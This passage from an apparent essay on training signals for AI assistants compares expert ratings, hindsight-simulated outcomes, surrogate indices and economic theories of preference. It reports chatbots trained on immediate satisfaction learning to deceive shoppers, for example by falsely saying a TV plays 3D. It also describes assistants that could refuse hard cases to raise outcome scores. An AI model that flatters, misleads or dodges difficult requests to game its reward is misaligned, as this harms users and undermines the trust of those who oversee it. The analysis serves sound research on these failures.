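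Family therapists only partly meet the conditions. They see straight away how a client reacts to a remark, and they have years of practice at reading such reactions, but they rarely learn how a family would have fared with different advice. Their intuition is therefore more trustworthy about whether the expectant parent will take offence than about whether an apology will mend the relationship. Practice with such immediate feedback may also explain how OpenAI's expert testers could sense that something was off about the flattering GPT-4o without being able to say exactly what.

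Philip Tetlock's research shows that expertise can add little accuracy when feedback is poor. For about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, publishing the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The forecasters estimated the chances that, for example, a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. As a group, they did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and simple rules that projected recent trends did better. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-read people from other fields.

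These forecasters often waited years for an outcome, and many of those who were wrong decided that they had been nearly right or merely early. Poor feedback may not fully explain their errors, because some political events are hard for anyone to predict. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues asked precise questions, most of which were settled within months, and scored everyone. Some volunteers without relevant credentials were consistently accurate. A developer who can score raters against known results may therefore find better judges than one who hires by reputation.

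AI safety research is one field in which experts get little feedback. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They had about ten minutes for each proposal.

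Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they agreed with researchers from the other pair 49% of the time, so discussion didn't help overall. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher felt strongly confident, which was in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. A more direct estimate, which requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

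The 77% measures how often experts shared a preference in cases selected for being clear. It can't show whether they were right, because there is no record of which proposals would have led to better research. Strong confidence predicted agreement, but this doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein's warning, because people who share an assumption can all be confident in the same judgement. A developer who trains on the filtered judgements also gets no guidance on the many cases where researchers were unsure.

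The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and only doing the research could settle those. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and more feedback might never resolve these disagreements.

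Models were also worse substitutes for the safety researchers than GPT-4.1 was for physicians. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The physicians had broken their judgement into specific criteria that an answer either met or didn't, while the safety researchers gave an overall verdict. If that explains the difference, experts are most useful for training when they can write down what they are looking for.

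### Fluent answers and other people's values

Experts may like the same qualities in an answer that users do. Borgohain and Mariathas mention research in which physicians preferred AI-written medical answers to clinicians' answers on most measures. That preference alone doesn't show whether the AI's answers were better or just fuller and smoother. If physicians share users' taste for fluent writing, consulting more physicians won't remove the bias. A criterion such as "tells the user to call for help" offers some protection, because the grader has to find a particular statement in the answer. Comparing experts' reactions to plain and decorated versions of the same answer would help show whether style sways them too.

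A physician doesn't learn from medical training how much discomfort a patient would accept for a longer life, and a therapist can't tell from one message how much the expectant parent wants to stay close to their brother. When experts disagree about such things, they may be expressing different values. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as something to study, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can erase meaningful differences between raters. A developer who trains on the majority view of five therapists would apply that majority's values to every user. Even if those therapists were more accurate about facts, that wouldn't give them the right to overrule a user on what matters in the user's own family.

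They can still judge part of the reply. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with users is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone has treated them unfairly. They suggest asking whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled or leaves room for other views. A therapist can answer this question about the Christmas reply without knowing how close the brothers' families are or who was in the right. The two trained raters agreed only modestly about endorsement, which suggests that even this narrower question needs clear criteria and several people to apply them.

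## The case for downstream outcomes

Users and experts usually rate a reply before anyone has acted on it. Supporters of downstream outcomes would judge advice by what happens afterwards, such as whether a program keeps working or whether the two brothers' families are still speaking by the summer. A flattering reply that leads to a bad decision would then get a low score, however much the user liked it. Outcomes can also reveal mistakes that experts don't know they are making, as happened when Philip Tetlock compared political forecasters' predictions with actual events.

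Waiting for outcomes would make training very slow, so one group of researchers simulated them.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) that a rating at the end of a conversation usually contains a forecast. A customer who has just chosen a TV on a chatbot's advice and gives the chatbot full marks is predicting that the TV will suit them. Most of the information behind that prediction came from the chatbot, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the customer too optimistic.

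Let s be the true state of the world after the conversation, such as which TVs have which features, and let z be the customer's state of mind, which determines what they do next. EU(s, z) is the total benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. Liang and colleagues then define two values:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

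hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a simulator

The chatbot can influence both values by changing what the customer buys. It can also raise the foresight value by changing what the customer believes about the purchase, but this does not affect the hindsight value as long as the simulator never sees the conversation.

In this invented example, a customer must have a TV with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that the cheapest TV has it. Buying that TV is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot tells the customer the true chance, and the customer leaves. A dishonest one persuades the customer that the chance is 95%, and the customer buys the TV.

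| Source of the estimate | Estimated chance of 8K | Value of dishonest advice | Value of honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived customer | 95% | +0.9 | 0 |
| Accurate simulator | 20% | −0.6 | 0 |
| Simulator that is too optimistic | 40% | −0.2 | 0 |
| Simulator that is far too optimistic | 60% | +0.2 | 0 |

Training can still favour honesty when the simulator's estimate is double the true chance. Liang and colleagues stress that a more persuasive chatbot can't make the simulator's errors worse. But the errors can still do harm, as the last row shows. A chatbot trained against a badly wrong simulator could learn to steer customers towards whatever products the simulator overrates.

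The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, looking N steps ahead misjudges the difference between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × (range of possible reward per step) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a range of 1, two chatbots can differ by at most 10 points in total. An estimate of that difference could be off by up to 3.1 points if the simulation runs ten steps ahead, and by up to 0.13 if it runs 40. A short simulation is probably enough for a question about a TV, but the effects of a family quarrel can last for years.

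### Satisfied customers with the wrong TV

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. Each customer wants one of ten kinds of product and has three options. The chatbot can see each option's price and eight features, though the list leaves some features unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about the one they need. The researchers score the result as follows:

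- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any option with the feature, divided by the price paid, if the product has it

One set of TVs in the study included two 8K models at $1,807 and $1,475 and a 4K model at $953. For a customer who needs 8K, the $1,475 model would score 1, the $1,807 model 0.82 and the 4K model −1.

Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the customers. It talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. It chose the shop right after the conversation in ordinary RLHF, but in the hindsight version it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons, with both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of replies without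 a separate reward model. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the two chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | Reinforcement learning | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight | Reinforcement learning | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | Reinforcement learning | 0.49 | 0.12 |

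With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without it. With hindsight feedback, average utility was positive, even when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. The researchers found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

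In the transcripts, one customer needed a TV that could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback misled the customer by saying that all three models could, although the cheapest one's listing didn't specify this. The customer bought the cheapest. The hindsight-trained chatbot pointed out that the listing didn't mention 3D and recommended the cheaper of the two suitable models.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something found out whether it met their requirement, and they could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

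| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost the same, so they didn't trust the deceptive one more, but they marked it down only after they saw the result. The evidence that immediate ratings push a chatbot towards deception comes from the simulated customers who supplied the training data.

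In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios, and made the same purchase decision 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement about shops could be as low as about 70%. The chatbots were also small even by 2025 standards, and participants didn't spend their own money. Nobody in this research trained a model on what happened after a real purchase.

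One failure would have gone unnoticed in a real shop too. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both a $950 model and a $770 model had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot wrote that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher worked as promised, so the customer had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The outcome of one choice doesn't show what the alternatives would have been like.

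### Programmers who felt faster

Even skilled people can misjudge a simple outcome, such as how long their work took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed AI on some of them.

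The programmers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

They were much better at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time they later reported, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some also found the work less tiring with AI. They may have mistaken ease for speed, much as the Harvard students mistook a smooth lecture for learning, but the trial didn't test this.

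The trial didn't compare trust in better and worse tools, so it doesn't show that users trust the worse ones more. If programmers overrate every tool by the same amount, their ratings still rank the tools correctly. The error matters when the choice is between using AI and working without it. Rewarding a coding assistant for the time people think it saved could teach it to step in when users would have finished sooner alone.

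Coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown is not a guide to the effect of current tools. METR (2026) tried to update the result with an experiment begun in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals ran from a clear saving to a 9% increase. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low a measure of the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

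Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six of a programmer's ten tasks and 60% on the other four, and all ten would take equally long without it. The true saving is 30%. If the programmer keeps the last four out of a trial because they would hate to do them without AI, the measured saving is 10%. An outcome is informative only when compared with what would have happened otherwise, and people who value a product highly may refuse to provide that comparison.

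### Correct answers that people did not use

Outcomes can also show that good answers aren't helping anyone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

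| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66 to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

About a quarter of the cases were lost because the model didn't get the information it needed or misinterpreted it. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Even more cases were lost because participants didn't use what the model had written. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good ones.

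Compared with the groups that had AI help, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition and chose the right course of action about as often. A physician who scored the models' answers to the full scenarios would have missed this problem, because those answers were mostly good. Scoring participants' decisions would give a developer a reason to train models to ask better questions and to make the most important advice hard to overlook.

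Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with the models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, these simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about extending hindsight simulation from shopping to medicine. A simulated customer who picks one of three TVs may behave much like a person, but a simulated patient may describe symptoms more completely than someone who is frightened or doesn't know what matters.

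The participants weren't ill, and doctors had decided in advance which answers were right, so the study measured decisions against expert judgement rather than patient outcomes. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones might be better at drawing out missing details.

### Predicting a result that is years away

When the result that matters is years away, a developer can use early signs to predict it. Medical researchers do this when they use tumour size to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into one prediction. They need older records that contain both the early signs and the final outcome, and a new experiment that contains only the early signs. Then

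surrogate index = average final outcome in the older records for people with the same early signs and background

estimated effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the comparison group

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Over the first six quarters, the average gain was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. They used records from three other places in California to work out how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted employment over the full nine years. Applying this to Riverside gave an estimate of 6.1 points, using data available more than seven years before the nine-year result. With only one quarter of data, the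 same method gave 1.1 points.

A developer could use the same method for advice about family quarrels. Suppose that, among past users, the chance of being on good terms with the relative after a year was

0.30 + 0.35 × (1 if they talked within a week, otherwise 0) + 0.02 × (satisfaction with the advice, from 1 to 7)

A new version of the assistant raises the share of users who talk to their relative from 40% to 60%, but lowers satisfaction by half a point. The estimated effect on the share of users on good terms with their relative is 0.35 × 0.20 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.06, a gain of six percentage points. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have rejected the new version.

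The crucial assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early signs capture everything about the treatment that affects the final outcome. It would fail here if the new version got people talking by drafting apologies they didn't mean, and the relative later saw through them. If the new version raises or lowers the chance of being on good terms by up to ten points in ways the early signs miss, the true effect could be anything from a loss of four points to a gain of 16. The method also assumes that the early signs predict the final outcome equally well for past and present users, and that nothing except the treatment makes users of the new version differ from users of the old one. Random assignment justifies the last assumption but not the other two.

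Athey and colleagues give the example of online adverts. If clicks predicted purchases when adverts were informative, a company might use clicks to judge a new advert. A clickbait advert would then look excellent, although people who click on it don't want the product. Clickbait is less likely to distort the prediction if it also uses the time people spend on the seller's website.

The same thing can happen when a developer trains a model to raise the index, because the model may change the early signs in ways not seen among past users. So the developer has to keep following some users for the full year and recheck the index after training. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early signs that have predicted long-term effects in several studies, but the signs that worked for job programmes won't help predict how family quarrels turn out.

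### Working out what the advice caused

People who ask an assistant about a family quarrel probably have more troubled families than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would make the advice look harmful. Randomly giving users different versions of the assistant solves this problem. But many other things affect how a family gets on, so the effect of a single reply is hard to detect. If half of families reconcile anyway and a better reply raises that share by two percentage points, a trial needs about 10,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

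A noisy outcome can still be a better training signal than a precise rating that favours worse replies. Suppose the scores from a reward model trained on outcomes have a correlation of only 0.05 with the true quality of replies. By the earlier formula, using them to choose the best of 16 replies would still improve quality by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas using ratings with a correlation of −0.3 would lower it by 0.53. The gain is small because an outcome doesn't identify which reply deserves the credit. If a user gets 20 replies from the assistant and then apologises, the developer has one outcome to divide among all 20.

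Collecting outcomes also intrudes on people's lives. To find out whether the couples are speaking, the developer would have to ask the user months later, and perhaps the sister-in-law, who never agreed to take part. Asking only volunteers is more respectful but may produce misleading results. Someone whose family has stopped speaking may not want to answer questions about it, just as some programmers didn't want to join METR's second experiment.

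Users can't see how their own families would have fared with different advice, but a randomised trial can show that one version leads to more reconciliations. It can't show which users would have been better off with the other version. Developers also can't arrange a follow-up test, as the Air Force Academy could by requiring students to take later courses, because they don't control whether users quarrel again.

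### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

Rewarding outcomes gives people a reason to avoid difficult cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital in New York and later by individual surgeon in both states. The figures included an adjustment for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might still prefer healthier patients:

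- Surgeons know things about a patient's condition that the records leave out, so the adjustment can't fully allow for them.
- Weak surgeons fall furthest behind good ones on very ill patients, so they can hide the gap by operating on healthier ones.
- Results for very ill patients vary more, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

In one survey that they cite, 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the published figures.

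This can improve a surgeon's record while more people die. In an invented example, a surgeon has 50 healthier patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 50 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. Without surgery, 20% of the sicker patients would die.

| Surgeon's policy | Deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Deaths among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 6 | 6% | 6 |
| Turns away the sicker patients | 1 | 2% | 11 |

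Earlier studies had found that fewer bypass patients died in New York after publication, but those studies included only people who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues looked at all elderly Medicare patients with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Surgery became more common overall but shifted towards healthier patients. Costs rose and patients' health outcomes got worse, especially among the sickest.

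Publication also had a benefit. As NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes, more of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run because hospitals might improve their care over time. Their estimate also assumes that nothing else changed heart care differently in the two states at the same time.

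An AI assistant could turn away difficult cases too. If training rewards good outcomes only among users who received advice, the assistant can raise its score by refusing to discuss the worst quarrels or the most confusing symptoms. Adjusting the score for difficulty would help only partly, because the assistant can judge difficulty from the whole conversation, while the adjustment might use a few broad categories. A better safeguard, which Dranove and colleagues used, is to count everyone who needed help, including those who got none. Harmful refusals would then lower the assistant's score, but the developer would have to find out what happened to the people it turned away.

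### Deciding which outcomes count

Even perfect records of what happened wouldn't settle which results are good. The simulated shop gives −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for leaving without one. Under this rule, a customer who would pay the lowest suitable price should buy only if the product has more than a 50% chance of meeting their requirement. If returns are easy and an unsuitable product scores only −0.25, the threshold falls to 20%. The second rule would reward a chatbot more for encouraging risky purchases, and data about TVs can't show which rule is right.

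How useful AI appears to be for programmers can depend on which outcome is measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. An assistant trained on time saved would encourage more of this work, even when it added little value.

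METR defined value as what the worker, their team or their managers would find valuable, and those people may disagree. The figures are also self-reported, and METR warns that they may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

In the family quarrel, the final outcome in the invented index was whether the relatives were on good terms after a year. An assistant trained on it would learn to encourage apologies, including from users who had done nothing wrong. For someone whose brother is abusive, breaking off contact may be the best result, but the index would count it as a failure. The developer could measure the user's well-being instead, but then an assistant could score well by helping the user feel better at the sister-in-law's expense.

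Liang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by letting each customer state a requirement before the conversation starts. The same approach would work for code that has to pass certain tests or a letter that has to reach a landlord by Friday. In these cases the user sets the goal, and the outcome shows whether the advice achieved it. The approach works less well when people seek advice because they don't yet know what they want. The expectant parent might want to be proved right at first, then decide after talking to their brother that they would rather make peace.

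## Whether users have true preferences behind their ratings, and who may overrule them

If an expectant parent wants to be proved right in December but wants to make peace in January, a developer has two conflicting wishes to train on. Economists have long argued about how to judge what is good for someone whose choices conflict. Many assume that the person has a settled preference that mistakes sometimes hide. If so, a developer might be able to recover it by correcting ratings for style, or by asking users again once they know more. Critics reply that the person may have no settled preference to recover.

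A separate dispute is about authority, because knowing what a user would prefer does not by itself give a developer the right to act on it when the user says otherwise.

### When choices hide what people want

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla probably shows both. A worker who puts all their retirement savings into their employer's stock may only show confusion, since workers in surveys rated their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

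Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ. The last column of the table gives a possible counterpart to each for AI assistants.

| Warning sign | Evidence from personal finance | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four companies, 25 to 43% of staff joined a savings plan within six months if they had to opt in, and 86 to 96% if they had to opt out | A user never changes the assistant's default manner |
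| Complexity | Each ten extra funds on offer went with participation 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower | A user rates a long medical answer they can't follow |
| Little experience | New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones | A user asks about a kind of quarrel they have never had before |
| Marketing | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten | An assistant describes its own reply as honest and objective |
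| Choices over time | Many workers at one company planned to save more soon, and almost none did | Criticism hurts now and helps later |

The last of these can make a user contradict their own instructions. Suppose a candid reply causes 4 points of discomfort when the user reads it and brings 6 points of benefit later, and the user gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. On Monday, both effects are in the future, so candour is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the user tells the assistant to be frank. On Friday, the user is reading the criticism, so candour is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the user marks the reply down, though neither the instruction nor the rating is a mistake.

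Beshears and colleagues would still use behaviour as evidence of people's preferences, but they would give extra weight to the choices of experienced people, to decisions made without a default, and to people with substantial training and no conflict of interest. They would also consider what people say about their own choices. For example, investors who picked low-fee index funds were more confident in their decision than those who picked expensive ones, so confidence helped to show whose choices to trust.

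That last clue is much less useful for assistants, because an assistant can create that confidence, as the agreeing replies did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Averaging over many users removes errors that cancel out, but Beshears and colleagues warn that some errors, such as overinvesting in an employer's stock, go in the same direction for most people. Most people probably share a liking for flattery too, so averaging wouldn't remove its effect.

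### Measuring experience instead

A developer could measure how people feel instead of asking what they prefer. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of living through it. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so the next morning he is indifferent between them, and his choices don't reveal that one of them hurts him.

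People with normal memories can make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, as did 65% of the 37 new participants in a replication.

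The explanation is that people judge an episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among participants whose pain clearly eased in the longer trial, average pain was 8.5 on a 14-point scale after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, the average of the worst and final pain is 8.5 for the shorter trial and about 6.5 for the longer one, even though the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus another 30 seconds of it.

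A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is also a judgement from memory. If the same pattern holds for conversations, a warm closing message could raise the rating of an hour of poor advice. However, none of these experiments involved an assistant, and all of them used short episodes that people passively endured.

Kahneman and colleagues propose the sum of momentary feelings over time as the correct measure of an episode. Suppose the Christmas reply that agrees with the parent gives them 3 points of comfort for two hours, and the rift it leads to lowers their mood by half a point for an hour a day over 100 days. The total is 6 − 50 = −44. If no rift follows, the total is +6 and the measure favours the flattering reply. But someone who asks for an honest opinion of their novel wants something other than the most pleasant experience. Kahneman and colleagues accept this, and apply their measure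 only where a separate value judgement has already made pleasure and pain the relevant criteria.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences altogether. They describe each choice by a set of options X and a condition d, such as the time of the choice or the way someone presented the options. Let C(X, d) be what the person chooses in that setting, and let G be the collection of settings that count. Then x is better for the person than y if

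y is not in C(X, d) for any setting (X, d) in G that offers both x and y

Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that these rankings can't form a cycle, and that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options. Their rule gives no ranking where choices conflict.

Suppose a user compares two answers about labetalol. Answer A gives the starting dose as 100 mg twice a day, and answer B gives it as 500 mg twice a day. The user prefers B, which is better written. A pharmacist then explains that 100 mg is the correct dose, and the user switches to A.

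| Settings that count | Result |
|---|---|
| Both ratings | Neither answer is better for the user |
| Only the rating after learning the dose | A is better |
| Only the rating before learning the dose | B is better |

The user's choices are the same in all three rows. The result depends entirely on which of them someone has decided to ignore.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can ignore a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For example, someone might choose x after hearing a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should trust the choice of x, because the person may not have been able to read the written part. Similarly, American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step into traffic wrongly believe the road is clear, so that choice does not reveal their preferences. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake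 as a choice made in a suspect setting that contradicts the person's choices in sound settings.

This justifies ignoring the first rating if the user had the correct dose in front of them and misread it. If they had no way of knowing the dose, they were choosing between two answers of unknown accuracy. That choice was reasonable, but it isn't evidence of which answer they would want if they knew what each contained. Either way, the later rating is the one to use.

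The quarrel is harder because there are reasons to distrust the parent's preference both before and after the brother's phone call. On the night itself, the parent may prefer the agreeing reply but doesn't know how the sister-in-law feels. After the call, the parent knows more but may prefer the disapproving reply out of guilt. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same difficulty with self-control. Some people trust choices made well in advance because temptation is absent, while others trust choices made in the moment because the person fully appreciates the reward only then.

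Asking the parent which of their two ratings should count would not settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel point out that when a person chooses between their earlier choices, they are making another choice, also at a particular time and in a particular mood. Giving that choice priority needs its own justification, and so would any further choice used to justify it.

Following the majority of a person's choices doesn't work either. There is no neutral way to count the settings in which a person chooses, and people may decide best in an unusual one. For assistants, a count would strongly favour immediate ratings because developers collect so many of them. Suppose 70% of users prefer the worse reply at first and 5% still do once they know the facts. A reward model trained on both kinds of rating will favour the better reply only if the later ratings make up more than about 31% of the total,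 so adding a few follow-ups to a large pool of immediate ratings won't change which reply it favours.

Some users are never in a position to judge the answers well, such as those who adopted a false belief from Claude and kept approving of the conversation. When all or most of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel would substitute the choices of similar people whose understanding is sound. They call this paternalism and have in mind people such as young children and those with dementia. A developer who replaced misinformed users' ratings with informed users' ratings would be extending the method to healthy adults.

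### A month without Facebook

A real experiment produced a conflict of this kind. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their reported wellbeing was higher by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued it less than people who had kept their accounts.

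People had wanted payment to give up Facebook, even though using it made them feel slightly worse on average. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of a product's benefit, based on what people would pay for it or accept to lose it, may overstate what Facebook does for its users. The result supports Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that continued use of a product doesn't prove its value.

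The later valuation is not necessarily the true one. A month away may have left people better informed by showing them what life without Facebook is like. But it may also have broken a habit and changed their tastes, and then neither valuation is more correct than the other. People also knew less about the news by the end, which matters to anyone who used Facebook to follow it. And they knew the experiment was about leaving Facebook, which could have affected what they said about their wellbeing.

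### Doubts about an inner rational self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that psychology gives no basis for picturing people as sensible agents led astray by error, which is an easy way to describe both the mistaken investor and the flattered parent. According to the paper, economists who try to "purify" choices imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and try to work out what the agent would choose if the shell stopped interfering. But these economists never explain how the inner agent reasons, or why its preferences would be complete and consistent.

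In a well-known experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups had the same options, a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, and there may be no correct value.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. His imaginary twin, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. In that case, removing every flaw in Joe's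 reasoning wouldn't uncover a stable preference. Li cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow, which suggests that people like Joe are common.

The argument also applies to statistical corrections of ratings. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for how a doctor should decide for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor would fit a model of the patient's choices that includes known biases, such as an exaggerated fear of losses, then set the biases to zero and act on the preferences that remain. Arena's style control similarly estimates how length affects votes and removes that effect. The corrected ranking may help predict which model people will find most accurate, but a voter who likes long answers might not recognise it as what they really wanted.

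Infante and colleagues make an exception for some energy customers. Some energy companies sell the same gas or electricity at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely call that a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without consulting anyone's taste. The labetalol answers are like the tariffs, since one dose is right whatever the patient thinks of it. Choosing between a brisk and a chatty explanation of the dose is more like choosing between cake and fruit. The quarrel contains both kinds of question. There is a fact about how hurt the sister-in-law is, but the parent may have no overall preference between comfort and candour.

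Others defend purification without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on an ideal process of reasoning. If a user wants accurate advice but prefers a reply they believe is inaccurate, their attitudes don't fit together, and we can point this out without appealing to an inner agent. This works well when the user has stated a goal, but it doesn't show which attitude they should give up, and some users might give up the goal rather than the preference.

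### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) proposed a way to help people without overruling them. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves all of them available, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at the front. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein argue that influence is unavoidable, because the cafeteria has to arrange its food in some way. An assistant can't avoid influencing users either, since each reply must have some tone and must either mention the sister-in-law or leave her out.

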